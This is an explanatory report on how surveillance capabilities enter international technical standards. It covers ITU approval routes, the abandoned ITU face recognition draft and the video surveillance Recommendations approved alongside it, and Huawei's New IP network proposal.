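# How surveillance capabilities enter international technical standards

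## How international technical standards are agreed and become binding

A technical standard is a written specification that products and services follow so that they work together or reach a common quality. Standards define, for example, the radio signals that pass between a phone and a mast, and the format in which a camera stores video. Standards bodies, organisations whose members agree technical specifications, publish thousands of standards. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) alone has more than 6,000 in force.

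Manufacturers follow these standards for practical reasons, since a phone that ignores the mobile standards cannot join a network. A function that a committee writes into a standard, including one for monitoring users, can therefore end up in equipment all over the world. Standards bodies differ considerably in their rules on who may propose such a function, who may object and how long objectors have.

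### Who sits in each body

The ITU is a United Nations agency in Geneva, and governments are its most powerful members. Iwanska (2025), in *Practical guidance to the ITU*, counts 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations as members. Its standardisation sector, ITU-T, writes standards, which it calls Recommendations, in study groups that each cover one field. A company can join as a sector member, with access to every study group, or more cheaply as an associate, with access to one. Universities have their own membership class. Under the ITU's *Membership categories*, all three classes may submit text and edit drafts, but only sector members join governments in making final decisions.

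Joining the ITU is harder for critics of surveillance than for companies that sell it. In 2025 a sector member paid up to 31,800 Swiss francs a year and an associate up to 10,600. A national organisation also needs approval from its own country's telecommunications agency, so, as Iwanska points out, a civil liberties group that criticises its government runs a high risk of refusal. Her guide suggests that such groups work through their country's delegation instead, but this also depends on the government's goodwill. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024), some large American companies have left the ITU amid criticism that its weak procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals.

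The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Under their common rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), each country has one vote in their joint committees. Countries that participate actively ("P-members") vote on the committee's proposals, while observers ("O-members") mainly receive documents and may comment. A company takes part through its national body, which can nominate the company's staff as experts.

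Companies and public agencies join the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) directly. The rules of ETSI (2026) provide for full, associate and observer members, and for weighted national votes. ETSI is also one of the regional partners in 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile phone networks. 3GPP (2024) requires its individual members to belong to one of the partners first. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, has no formal membership. The online guide *Why standards exist, and who writes them* explains that participation is open and that people take part as individuals. Many of them, however, have an employer with an interest in the result.

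### What counts as consensus

All these bodies aim for consensus. The ISO/IEC rules define it most fully, as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests", after a process that tries to take account of everyone's views. Consensus need not mean unanimity. The committee's leadership judges whether it exists and determines, case by case, which interests count as concerned. Objectors have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but they have no veto, and the leadership may record the objection and carry on with the draft.

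The IETF works by "rough consensus", which is also a chair's judgement of whether the group has properly answered each objection. Agreement from 51 per cent of the group is not enough, and 99 per cent is more than is needed. Working groups sometimes hum instead of raising hands, because people count a show of hands as if it were a vote, according to *The IETF, and reading the record*. The same guide says that in a 3GPP decision by email, a delegate who does not comment within the allowed period counts as agreeing. ETSI leaves more to the chair's diplomacy. Its *Chair's Guide* asks chairs to try for consensus on every issue, including the approval of drafts.

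Where a country or region has its own regulatory requirement, 3GPP specifications must include it as an option, and 3GPP says its technical groups "should not debate the inclusion or rejection of such options". Delegates can presumably still argue about how the option should work. But a government whose domestic law requires a function does not have to persuade the committee to include it, which is a large advantage for anyone seeking an interception feature.

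These differences give proposers a reason to consider venue choice, which means taking a proposal to the body most likely to accept it, or to a second body after the first refuses.

### From contribution to work item

A standard starts with a contribution, a document in which a member proposes text or a new subject. At the ITU, working parties and their smaller rapporteur groups debate it, and formal votes are possible but unusual, according to CADE's *International Telecommunication Union*, a guide from a civil society project. If the study group agrees to take the subject up, it becomes a work item, which is a planned standard with named editors. The ITU publishes a record for each work item, listing its status, approval process, expected date and supporting members. Only members have access to working documents, so outsiders can see that a standard on a subject is planned but often can't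 see what is in it.

ISO and IEC hold votes at more stages. A new proposal goes to a ballot of 12 weeks by default. To pass, it needs approval from two thirds of the participating members (P-members) that vote, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must commit experts. A committee draft then usually circulates for comment for at least eight weeks. All national bodies vote on the next version over 12 weeks. If that vote leads to technical changes, there is normally another, usually a final vote lasting six weeks. The draft passes each of these votes if two thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

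The vote count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments. If a country's comments are not clearly technical, the committee's secretary consults that country, and the matter goes to the organisation's management board if they cannot agree. A country that opposes a camera standard because it would make mass identification cheap therefore has to state its objection in technical terms for its negative vote to count.

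To meet an urgent market need, a committee can also use a lighter procedure and publish a Publicly Available Specification by simple majority. The specification can be a document that an outside organisation has already published. It lasts at most six years unless the committee converts it into something more permanent.

### One ITU draft, two routes

An ITU study group might draft a standard for how mobile networks should log which subscriber connected, where and when. Once the draft is finished, the next step depends on whether the group treats it as having policy or regulatory implications.

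If it sees none, the draft takes the alternative approval process (AAP), the fast route. The study group or one of its working parties gives "consent", meaning that it considers the text mature. The director of ITU-T's secretariat then posts the text for a four-week Last Call, during which governments and sector members may comment. If nobody sends anything beyond typographical corrections, the draft becomes a Recommendation when the four weeks end, without another meeting. If there are comments, experts normally revise the text and a three-week Additional Review follows, after which the text is approved if nobody comments. The text goes back to a study group meeting if it still draws comments, or if the chair sends it there directly. According to the ITU's *Standards approval*, the whole process takes two months on average and at least about five weeks, compared with about four years for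 approval and publication until the mid-1990s.

If the group does see policy implications, the logging draft takes the traditional approval process (TAP), the slow route, which the ITU's *Resolution 1* (2022) sets out:

- The study group or a working party "determines" that the draft is mature, and the director announces that the next study group meeting will decide on it. The invitation and a summary must reach all members at least three months before that meeting, and the full text must be out in the official languages at least one month before.
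- The director asks governments, and only governments, whether the study group may consider approval. At least 70 per cent of the replies must be in favour. If no government replies, the group may also go ahead.
- At the meeting, the government delegations must approve the text without opposition. A delegation can abstain, put a reservation on record or ask for up to four more weeks to think.

The wait is therefore at least three months. In practice it depends on the gap between study group meetings. In the ITU's *e-Flash Talks AAP With TSAG Chair*, Gary Fishman, who led the design of the fast route, says this gap was nine months before the reform. With a gap of that length, a draft ready on 1 March could become a Recommendation in April by the fast route or in December by the slow one, with the same formal status either way.

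A dissenting government also has more power on the slow route, where one opposed delegation can stop approval at the meeting. A deadlocked text can still go to the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, a conference held every four years at which governments can vote. On the fast route, if members cannot settle their differences over a draft at a meeting, it passes unless at least two governments oppose it. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *Proposed modification to ITU-T Recommendation A.8* (2020) reproduces this rule in full.

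### Who decides that a text has policy implications

The study group decides whether a text takes the slow or the fast approval route. Under Resolution 1, the slow route is the default for texts with policy or regulatory implications, such as those on tariffs or numbering plans, and for texts whose scope is in any doubt. The fast route is the default for everything else. The secretariat announces a proposed route when the ITU approves the general area of study. Until the group sends the text to Last Call, any government or sector member can ask in writing for a change, with reasons and a seconder. The governments and companies present settle the request by consensus, or governments vote if no consensus is reached.

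The ITU's *Resolution 40* (2024) lists the topics that study groups must consider when they make this judgement. They include the right of the public to correspond, the secrecy and authenticity of telecommunications, and numbering, naming, addressing and identification. The logging draft would touch at least two of these. The list does not name privacy or human rights. Study groups weigh the topics, and none automatically triggers the slow route. Fishman estimated that about 90 per cent of Recommendations would qualify for the fast route.

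If a fast-route draft reaches a study group meeting, a single government present can still declare that the text has, or may have, policy or regulatory implications. The draft then goes back to a new Last Call or moves to the slow route, where one objection can block it, unlike on the fast route. In 2020 the Asia-Pacific governments proposed narrowing the declaration to cover only changes made after Last Call. Resolution 1 still allows a change of route at this stage, and the ITU's *About AAP* lists "moved to TAP" as a status code; one face recognition draft has changed routes. The ITU used the slow route to approve the current edition of the fast-route rule (ITU, 2024), which left the process unchanged.

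But this chance exists only if there is a meeting. If no member sends a substantive comment during the four-week Last Call, the text becomes final without one. A small telecommunications ministry, with a few staff to follow every study group, could easily miss a draft in that time.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Publication by a standards body does not make an international standard binding. The ITU describes its Recommendations as non-mandatory until countries adopt them into national law. Governments can make standards compulsory in several ways.

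A standard becomes binding most directly when a legislature or regulator names it in law, which gives the committee's text legal force. Fort also notes this step for AI standards. The International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty among ITU member states, refer to ITU-T Recommendations. The European Union uses a softer form, in which a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the EU law behind it once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standard. European bodies have been writing such standards for AI.

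Standards can also become binding through the licences that telecommunications operators usually need. A regulator can make conformity with a particular specification a condition of the licence. The operator then has little choice about installing a surveillance function, even if the standard treats it as optional.

Public purchasing can make a standard binding without legislation. ITU Recommendations serve as guidelines for buying equipment and approving terminals, according to ITWissen's IT glossary entry *ITU telecommunications (ITU-T)*. When a city or police force cites a standard in a tender for cameras, a supplier that does not meet it loses the contract. Purchasing may well matter more than legislation for surveillance equipment, because public authorities are such important customers.

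Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member governments to use relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete as a basis for their technical regulations. Governments are exempt where a standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, for instance because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. Article 2.2 lists national security, health and safety among the legitimate objectives. The duty applies only when a government regulates a product, so a country with no technical rules for cameras does not have to adopt any. But a country that wants to exclude a function from cameras sold on its market may have to explain why it departs from an international standard that includes it, and exporters can use the standard to argue against the exclusion.

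The WTO committee that oversees the agreement has set six principles for judging whether a standard counts as international, including openness, transparency, and impartiality and consensus, so not every industry specification qualifies. ISO and IEC say their procedures safeguard these principles. This is one reason a company may prefer to take its specification through a formal body rather than simply publish it.

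### Four routes for surveillance capabilities

A surveillance capability is a function that lets someone other than the user observe, identify, record or cut off a person's activity. Proposals to put such functions into standards have come by four routes. Vendors of cameras and recognition software write the features their customers want into the requirements for a whole class of systems. Engineers who propose new network designs build ways to identify or control users into the protocols that carry the traffic. Legislators require lawful interception, the copying of a named target's communications to an authority under a legal order, and committees then work out the technical details. An intelligence agency can promote an encryption standard with a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets a party who knows of it get past the protection.

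## Face recognition and video surveillance standards at the ITU

Chinese companies and research institutes have proposed standards for surveillance cameras at the ITU since at least 2006. ITU experts began work on their best-known proposal, a set of requirements for face recognition, in 2017, but the ITU dropped it in April 2021 after long discussions among governments. Most of the press coverage dates from December 2019, when drafts leaked, so it leaves out this outcome. It also leaves out the eighteen other standards on video surveillance and cameras that the same study group completed between 2017 and early 2022. One of them gives searching for a person from a photograph as its first example of use.

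### From a service description to a face recognition draft

Cameras fall within the ITU's field because the ITU treats surveillance as a telecommunication service. It defines the service as one that captures video and sound remotely over a managed network and presents them to an "end user", meaning the person watching. The definition gives no role to the people on camera.

In November 2006 a research academy under China's Ministry of Information Industry submitted *Visual surveillance service description* (2006) to Study Group 16, the ITU group that handled multimedia. The standards that followed form three layers. The F.743 series sets requirements for what a surveillance system should be able to do. The H.626 series describes the architecture, which covers the system's components and how they connect. The H.627 series defines the protocols the components use to exchange messages.

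ITU requirements standards covered automatic recognition well before anyone proposed a face recognition standard. F.743.1, from April 2015, covers "intelligent" surveillance, in which software identifies specific objects, behaviours or attributes in the video. According to the ITU's summary (2015), the system turns the video into structured data, which it can transmit, archive or act on.

In September 2017 China Telecom, a state-owned operator, proposed a new work item on requirements for face recognition systems and supplied a first text, which the ITU lists as *F.FRSReqs* (2017). The study group met in Macao in October, and on 24 November the ITU registered a work item provisionally named F.FRAVSReqs, under the title *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). This title covered only the use of face recognition in surveillance, whereas China Telecom's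 had covered face recognition systems in general.

In June 2018, China Telecom, the equipment maker ZTE, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences jointly proposed four more clauses for the draft (ITU, *F.FRAVSReqs*, 2018). The editor posted an updated draft on 14 October 2019, during a study group meeting in Geneva (ITU, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance*, 2019).

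By then the surveillance work had its own expert group, Question 12/16. ("Question" is the ITU's name for a standing topic assigned to a group of experts, which is led by a rapporteur.) The study group's report on its work from 2017 to 2021 (ITU, 2022) lists Yuan Zhang of China Telecom as rapporteur and Haitao Zhang of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications as her associate. Yuan Zhang was also one of the two editors of the face recognition draft. Noah Luo, who chaired the whole study group, had a Huawei email address.

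People from the organisations that proposed the draft also ran the meetings that discussed it. This is not unusual at the ITU. In the same study group, an engineer from Microsoft led the work on video coding and one from Mitsubishi Electric led the work on vehicles. But a rapporteur has some influence over which subjects get time and when a text is considered mature, and on this subject the rapporteurs came from companies with products to sell.

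### What the Financial Times found in the leaked drafts

The Financial Times reported on leaked ITU documents in early December 2019. ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for face recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. The United States had already blacklisted ZTE and Dahua on national security grounds, according to CFR's *Cyber Week in Review* (2019).

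The list of suggested uses was one of two parts of the face recognition draft that drew most of the criticism. LiCAS.news' *Chinese tech firms seek to sway UN over facial recognition standards* lists police monitoring of people in public spaces, arresting criminals and checking that employees are at work. Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019) adds spotting specific targets in crowds.

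The other was a requirement to store certain features of each detected face in a database, including race, skin colour, face shape, birthmarks, scars and other demographic characteristics. This seems to me the more serious of the two because it would have shaped the product itself.

Software can compare two photographs of a face without a label for race. A stored field for race is useful mainly for sorting or searching for people by race, and Chinese authorities were using face recognition to monitor ethnic minorities at that time.

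Human rights lawyers told the newspaper that the proposals read more like policy recommendations than technical specifications. Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, a freedom of expression group, said that ITU standards meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present", according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*. Ansari also thought the technology was too immature for standards. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights online, said that African states that lack the resources to write their own standards tend to accept what China and the ITU put forward. Members of national delegations said that companies, rather than governments, were increasingly writing ITU standards.

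The newspaper also reported that in June 2019 the ITU had accepted a standard from ZTE and China Mobile for smart street lights, with an option to mount video monitoring on the lamp posts. A source who worked closely with the ITU said the standard closely mirrored ZTE's own product, Smart Street 2.0.

Such standards have an ordinary commercial rationale. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) described the proposals as a way to let different companies' surveillance technology work together. That benefits cities that own cameras from several makers, as well as any maker whose design becomes the common one. The expert group's terms of reference, in the ITU's *Intelligent visual systems and services*, justify its work by market size, citing a forecast that visual surveillance would grow from about $37 billion in 2018 to about $68 billion in 2023.

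The evidence about the draft's content is thin, though. Outsiders cannot read the draft, and the outlets that described it all relied on the Financial Times, so their agreement does not confirm its account. The editor updated the text in October 2019, so the leaked version may not have been the latest. The ITU's public records are better evidence for the dates. *Corporations and the making of public standards in international law* places the Chinese push for a face recognition standard in the autumn of 2019, but the records show that China Telecom made its proposal two years earlier.

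### How the work stopped

The companies expected to finish the draft by the end of 2019 and then send it through the ITU's fast approval route. According to the work item's record, it was moved to the slow route, TAP, in March 2020, and the change was confirmed in June 2020.

The expert group may have changed the route at its online meeting from 31 March to 2 April 2020, leaving the study group to confirm the decision in June. Before the June meeting, the European Union and fourteen European countries, including France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway, put the request in writing. The ITU lists their contribution, dated 8 June, as *F.FRAVSReqs* (2020), with a subtitle requesting the change from the fast route to the slow one. Canada and the United States submitted a joint paper a day later, listed with the subtitle "Proposed way forward". Both papers are closed to the public,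 so their arguments are unknown.

The study group met online from 22 June to 3 July 2020. Question 12 held twelve sessions and debated "the various ways forward" for the face recognition draft without reaching consensus, according to the meeting summary by the ITU (2020). The change of route had gone through, but the group left open what to do with the text and invited more contributions.

At the next full meeting, in April 2021, the ITU agreed to stop the work. The ITU's (2021) summary of that meeting doesn't mention the draft in its account of Question 12, but the study group's later report to the ITU's four-yearly assembly does, calling facial recognition a "controversial area of work" and giving the outcome as "discontinued after lengthy discussions involving a number of Member States".

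The ITU has published no fuller explanation, but the draft's supporters may have seen little point in going on because they expected objections. Under the voting rules, once the draft was on the slow route, it could pass only at a meeting where no government delegation opposed it. Fourteen European countries had signed a paper of "observations" on the text, and Canada and the United States had a proposal of their own.

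The leak probably mattered as well. European governments are ITU members and could have read the drafts from the beginning, but they made their joint request two and a half years after the item was registered and six months after the newspaper report. If the leak prompted the request, the delay arose because officials in each capital had not noticed that a multimedia group in Geneva was handling a face recognition text.

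### What the ITU approved meanwhile

The study group's report lists eighteen new or revised surveillance Recommendations finished between 2017 and early 2022, counting two on software-defined cameras, whose functions an operator can change by loading new software. Some are harmless or nearly so, such as one on home surveillance systems. Others cover cloud storage, big data and the exchange of footage between systems.

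The ITU publishes exact dates for three texts that bear most directly on recognition. All three took the fast route.

| Recommendation | Subject | Consent | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| F.743.7 | Search and analysis of large volumes of surveillance video | 29 March 2019 | 14 May 2019 |
| F.743.12 | Video analysis close to the cameras | 30 April 2021 | 13 June 2021 |
| H.627.3 | Protocols for intelligent surveillance systems | 28 October 2022 | 14 December 2022 |

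The three approvals came 46, 44 and 47 days after consent. A substantive comment during Last Call normally triggers an extra review, which brings the fast route to at least 49 days. So almost certainly no government or company sent a substantive comment on any of the three standards.

The study group consented to F.743.12 at the same meeting that ended the face recognition work, and its comment period ran over the following weeks. The governments that had spent a year on the face recognition draft apparently let it pass. Its content partly explains why. According to the ITU's *Requirements for edge computing in video surveillance* (2021), it lets a system run "intelligent" video analysis and store data near the cameras rather than in a distant data centre, which saves bandwidth and shortens response times. This mostly concerns where the computing happens, but it also makes analysis cheaper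 on a large network of cameras.

### What F.743.7 requires

F.743.7, *Requirements for big data enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019), is the clearest example of what an approved text can contain. The ITU approved it in May 2019, more than six months before the leak, and the full text is in the ITU's *Big data* collection. To claim conformity, a supplier must meet without deviation any clause that uses the words "is required to", but may leave out functions that the text introduces with "is recommended".

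The text opens with examples in which a user supplies an image of a "target person" and the system searches a large body of footage for matches by face, clothing colours or body features. For a vehicle, the user can enter a licence plate, type, colour or brand, and the system displays the vehicle's path across several videos.

The numbered requirements follow. A system that conforms must, among other things:

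- search for objects across many cameras by different features, and keep capturing video of the objects selected (SRV001 and SRV002);
- find particular events, such as people gathering (SRV004);
- analyse people's behaviour, for instance routes that recur and frequent entry and exit (SRV010);
- analyse vehicles' behaviour, including a first appearance in an area and vehicles travelling together (SRV011);
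- display predictions, with trends in certain types of crime as the example (SRV012);
- combine the video with other kinds of data, and share a display with outside platforms such as one for intelligence analysis (SRV016 and SRV020).

A further clause covers the retrieval of a person's or vehicle's movements, live or from the archive, but the ITU only recommends that function.

Face matching appears in the examples but not in the requirements just listed. SRV001 refers to "different abstract features", so a supplier could arguably conform with a system that finds people by clothing and build. The service requirements also contain no field for race. In those two respects the approved text is milder than the face recognition draft as the Financial Times described it. In other respects it goes at least as far, since the ITU text makes behaviour analysis and crime prediction compulsory functions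 for any supplier that claims to conform. The scope covers performance and security requirements but has no heading for privacy.

Five years later, in February 2024, the ITU added H.626.6, which defines an architecture for big data in video surveillance based on F.743.7. According to the summary by the ITU (2024), its purposes include more efficient retrieval and data mining "across time and space range".

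### Training, protocols and vehicles

Other texts passed through the same three layers. One is H.626.5, *Architecture for intelligent video surveillance systems*, which the ITU issued in 2019 and revised in March 2022 (ITU, 2022). The system it describes analyses images or streams from cameras and stores the results with information from the devices and from human annotators. Users can query this store or subscribe to notifications (ITU, 2022). A subscription presumably alerts an operator when something of interest turns up, without the need for a search.

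H.627.3 supplies the protocols for that architecture. Dahua, Huawei, China Telecom and Beijing Zhongdun Security Technology Development backed it. The ITU registered the item, then called H.PIVSS, on 5 March 2021, a few weeks before it stopped the face recognition work. The early record, the ITU's *Protocols for intelligent video surveillance systems* (2021), gives the purpose as acquiring "recognition information" and passing it between parts of the system. This information includes video slices, images and structured descriptions. The summary of the approved version, in the ITU's *Protocols for intelligent video surveillance systems* (2022), omits that phrase and describes interfaces and message flows. The editors may only have tidied the wording, but someone who reads only the published summary would have a harder time seeing that the protocol carries the output of recognition software.

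Dahua started another item in the same weeks. On 31 March 2021 it proposed requirements for training algorithms in surveillance systems, in the ITU's *F.ATVSReqs* (2021), and the April meeting accepted the proposal. The study group consented to the result in October 2022, and it became F.743.22 that December. In the summary by the ITU (2022), the reason for the standard is that analysis algorithms need a large amount of footage from real scenes to identify things accurately. The training system therefore works in a loop:

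1. It collects video and images from the surveillance system.
2. It supports the selection of samples and their annotation.
3. It trains an algorithm on the samples.
4. It deploys the algorithm back into the surveillance system, which goes on producing footage for the next round.

The standard sets separate requirements for collecting samples, annotating them and training. Under this design, people who walk past a camera may end up in the training data for the next version of the software. The summary doesn't specify faces, and the same process would also work for detecting smoke or fallen trees. But the 2019 reporting raised a similar concern, noting that Chinese companies could use images from African countries to improve their recognition of darker-skinned faces. In December 2025 the ITU added accompanying protocols, H.627.4, which it describes as a guide for designing, developing and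 using such training systems (ITU, 2025).

Two more standards concern the quality of the analysis. F.743.19, from December 2022, sets grades for the analysis functions of cameras, including target detection, feature extraction and behaviour identification (ITU, 2022). F.743.29, from March 2025, deals with what the ITU's *Requirements and framework of model generalization system in intelligent video surveillance* (2025) calls "model generalization". The study group has also worked on T.627, a test specification based on the H.627 protocols, and has explored a pilot project for checking surveillance products against it.

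F.VRVS, a draft on requirements for vehicle recognition in surveillance systems, is a rare case of an item that has been neither approved nor dropped. The ITU registered it in August 2018, and its editors include both editors of the face recognition draft. As of March 2025 it was still under study, on the fast route and with low priority, according to the ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018). A licence plate identifies a car's owner more reliably than many face recognition systems identify a passer-by, yet no group of governments appears to have asked for the slow route for F.VRVS.

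The face recognition draft failed while many related texts passed, probably in part because of its name. Officials and journalists can easily understand "face recognition" in a title, unlike "edge computing" or "algorithm training". The draft's reported content was also worse, since none of the public summaries of the approved texts mentions race. It was also the only one of these texts that had been in the newspapers. These explanations are compatible, and the public record does not show precisely how much each mattered.

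At its April 2021 meeting, the study group moved a different text, on requirements for distributed ledgers (shared databases such as blockchains) in "secure human factor services", to the slow route. It sent three texts from Question 12 by the fast route at the same meeting.

The expert group continued after the dispute. At the June 2020 meeting it changed its title from video surveillance to "Intelligent visual systems and services". It is now Question 7 of Study Group 21 for 2025 to 2028, with the same rapporteur and associate rapporteur. Its remit has expanded to include machine vision and the metaverse, according to the ITU's *Intelligent visual systems and services*. "Security and privacy aspects" is one of eighteen study items.

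### Biometric surveillance standards at other bodies

Like the ITU, ISO and IEC have a standard for finding people on camera. ISO/IEC 30137-1 is about using biometrics, the identification of people by physical or behavioural traits, in video surveillance. The first edition, described in ISO's *Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems*, covers live comparison against watchlists and the analysis of footage after an event. Face recognition is expected to be the usual method, but the standard includes guidance on others such as gait. It also defines performance measures and gives advice on choosing and placing cameras.

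A second edition of ISO's *Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems* replaced the first in March 2024. Its scope extends to software that infers attributes such as gender and age, and to related functions such as measuring queues or raising an alert about abandoned baggage.

Two features that critics found in the ITU draft, searching for wanted people in public places and labelling people by demographic attributes, appear in similar form in an ISO/IEC standard that caused no comparable dispute. The ISO/IEC document, however, gives guidance on how to design a system that works, while the ITU's requirements texts list functions that a conforming system must have. The ISO/IEC scope names age and gender as attributes, but not race. The document also had to pass several rounds of voting by national bodies, which gives objectors more chances than a four-week comment period.

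The IEEE, a professional association of engineers whose standards arm is open to companies, has its own technical standard for face recognition systems, IEEE 2945-2023. The British standard BS 9347:2024 is a code of practice on the ethical use of face recognition in video surveillance, so it addresses the organisations that install and operate the cameras. A supplier can meet every requirement in F.743.7 without considering whether a particular search is justified, but a code for operators can raise that question. As a national code, BS 9347 has no direct force in the countries where, according to the 2019 reporting, governments adopt ITU standards as policy.

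## The New IP proposal and control inside the network

In September 2019 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, brought the ITU a plan called New IP to change how networks carry data. Every packet could have carried proof of who sent it, and a network that received unwanted traffic could have asked the sender's network to cut the sender off. In December 2020 two ITU study groups declined to start work on the plan, but parts of it have since returned under other names.

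### How the Internet Protocol carries a packet

The internet breaks data into packets, each with a header and a payload. The Internet Protocol (IP) defines the header, which holds the addresses of the sender and the receiver. A router, the device that passes packets between networks, reads the destination address, queues the packet and sends it towards that address. It can do this without reading the payload, which might be part of an email, a video call or a bank transfer, and it usually treats all packets alike. If the queue gets too long, the router drops packets. Engineers call this "best effort" service because the network doesn't guarantee that a packet will arrive, or when. Many networks also fail to check that the sender's address is genuine, so an attacker can forge it.

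### What Huawei asked the ITU to do

Huawei took its plan to the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group (TSAG), which advises the ITU's standardisation sector on its priorities and working methods. The plan's main document, C-83, is dated 10 September 2019. The ITU's record of it, *New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2019), lists four sources: Huawei, the operators China Mobile and China Unicom, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, names CAICT, a research institute under the ministry, instead of the ministry.

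C-83 proposed a change in the ITU's programme rather than a finished protocol for approval. According to ETNO, the association of European telecommunications operators, the proponents wanted the ITU's next four-yearly assembly to give the standardisation sector a leading role in a "top-down design for the future network". Huawei also gave a tutorial on the technology and suggested that study groups set up new Questions, the ITU's standing topics, to work on it.

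*Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?* (Mueller and Yoo, 2023) reconstructs the New IP design from internal ITU documents and Huawei's research papers. Mueller and Yoo found that manufacturers could not have implemented any part of the proposals, because Huawei had described functions and left the details for later.

One of these functions was a "contract", a new field between the header and the payload that would list the packet's requirements, such as a maximum delay, for each router to read. Huawei's examples included remote surgery, traffic management for autonomous vehicles, and factories that control machinery over a network. The IETF had tried twice before to offer something better than best effort. Its Integrated Services design, from 1994, reserves capacity on every router along a path, but each router has to track every reservation, which becomes impractical on a large network. Differentiated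 Services, from 1998, sorts packets into priority classes, which is much easier to run but gives no firm guarantee. Huawei hoped to provide firm guarantees without making routers track every reservation, by putting the reservation request inside the packet.

New IP would also have changed addresses. IPv6 addresses, used in the newest version of IP, are all 128 bits long, which Huawei considered wasteful for small, cheap sensors. A New IP address could vary in length and in what it identified. Its first bits would indicate how the router should read the rest, for example as a device, a piece of content or a geographical position. *An analysis of the "New IP" proposal to the ITU-T*, Sharp's discussion paper for the Internet Society, lists "people ID" among the kinds of identifier that the flexible format was meant to hold.

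The remaining functions came under the heading "intrinsic security". Huawei argued that the internet's designers had overlooked security, and that the internet's main weakness was that it had no way to verify where a packet came from. In March 2020 Huawei sent Study Group 17, the ITU's security group, a paper describing these functions more fully. Most of what outsiders know about the sender checks and the shut-off comes from that paper.

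### One packet through both designs

Suppose a customer of a Portuguese operator requests a page from a news site hosted in Canada. The packet carrying the request leaves the operator's network, crosses one or more transit networks and arrives at the site's provider.

Today the Portuguese operator knows which customer is using the source address because it assigned the address. It can log, delay or drop the packet. It can also check that the address is genuine, though Sharp points out that many operators have equipment that can do this but leave the function off. Under New IP, the operator's routers would check the sender's identifier and add a cryptographic code for the receiving network to verify. The packet would also carry a separate encrypted value, derived partly from an identifier tied to the subscriber's real identity, and the operator's routers would check this value before letting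 the packet out.

A transit network can already read a packet's source and destination addresses and drop any packet it likes. It can also inspect any payload the sender has not encrypted, a practice known as deep packet inspection. It normally has little basis for charging more for one packet than for another, since priority marks mean little outside the network that set them. With the New IP contract, every network on the path could see how demanding a packet was and set its price accordingly. A transit network might also learn more from the destination address. If the address named an item of content rather than a server, the network would learn which page the customer had asked for.

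The encrypted identity value would be of little use to the transit network because only the Portuguese operator would hold the key. The value would also change with each flow (a stream of related packets), so an outsider could not use it to link all of one customer's activity.

Today the Canadian provider cannot verify a packet's source address. If the traffic is hostile, the provider can filter packets as they arrive or ask the Portuguese operator for help. Under New IP, its routers would check the cryptographic code and discard any packet that failed. If packets that passed still arrived in abnormal numbers, the provider could ask an "accountability agent" running in the Portuguese network to cut the sender off.

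Anyone in Canada who wanted the customer's name would need the Portuguese operator's help under either design. Today the operator has to search its records for whoever held the address at that moment, and a forged address doesn't identify the sender. Under New IP the packet would contain information linking it to the subscriber, so tracing would presumably work as long as the operator kept the key and the recipient kept the packet.

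### What the documents specified and what critics inferred

The Financial Times made New IP widely known in late March 2020. It reported built-in "tracking features" and a "shut up command", and concluded that the new protocols would build authoritarianism into the internet's foundations.

The proposal did include the shut-off. Huawei presented it as a defence against denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. Mueller and Yoo, who are otherwise sceptical of the alarm over New IP, consider it "ripe for abuse", since a network could send a false complaint to silence someone in another country. A government can already block a foreign site at its own border, but the shut-off would let it try to stop the site at its source.

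The documents do not specify whether the sender's operator could refuse a request or whether the system would carry it out automatically. This seems to be the most important gap in the design, and remote shut-off of AI chips raises the same issue. If operators could refuse, the function would be little more than a standard form for the complaints networks already send each other. If the process were automatic, a foreign network could cut off a sender without anyone in the sender's country reviewing the case.

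Some critics attributed more central control to New IP than the documents describe. Hogewoning, a staff member at RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, wrote in *Do We Need a New IP?* that centralised authorities would control access and forwarding, and could signal network elements to block a particular flow of data. The security paper of March 2020 instead describes a request from one network to another, with no central authority between them. Hogewoning's reading had some basis, since by his account staff of Huawei and its research arm Futurewei had repeatedly presented New IP as a chance to redesign internet governance from the top down. But he also noted that the proposals contained few technical details.

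Other critics, including Emily Taylor and colleagues in a 2022 book chapter, argued that permanent identifiers for people and objects would allow tracing on a new scale. Mueller and Yoo reply that Huawei proposed only a format that could hold many kinds of address, and that anyone who wanted addresses for content or people would still have to design them. Such a design need not harm privacy. The research project Named Data Networking, for example, addresses content directly, and its packets carry no information about who requested it. But the proponents had listed people among the things an address might identify, so critics had reason to ask how addresses for people would work.

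Better evidence supported the charge that Huawei wanted to replace the Internet Protocol. The first substantive slide of its tutorial showed today's protocols and several others merging into a single future network.

The tracing might also have done little to improve safety. Attackers often work through computers they have taken over, so a verified identity would frequently lead investigators to another victim.

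### The objections of the internet's technical bodies

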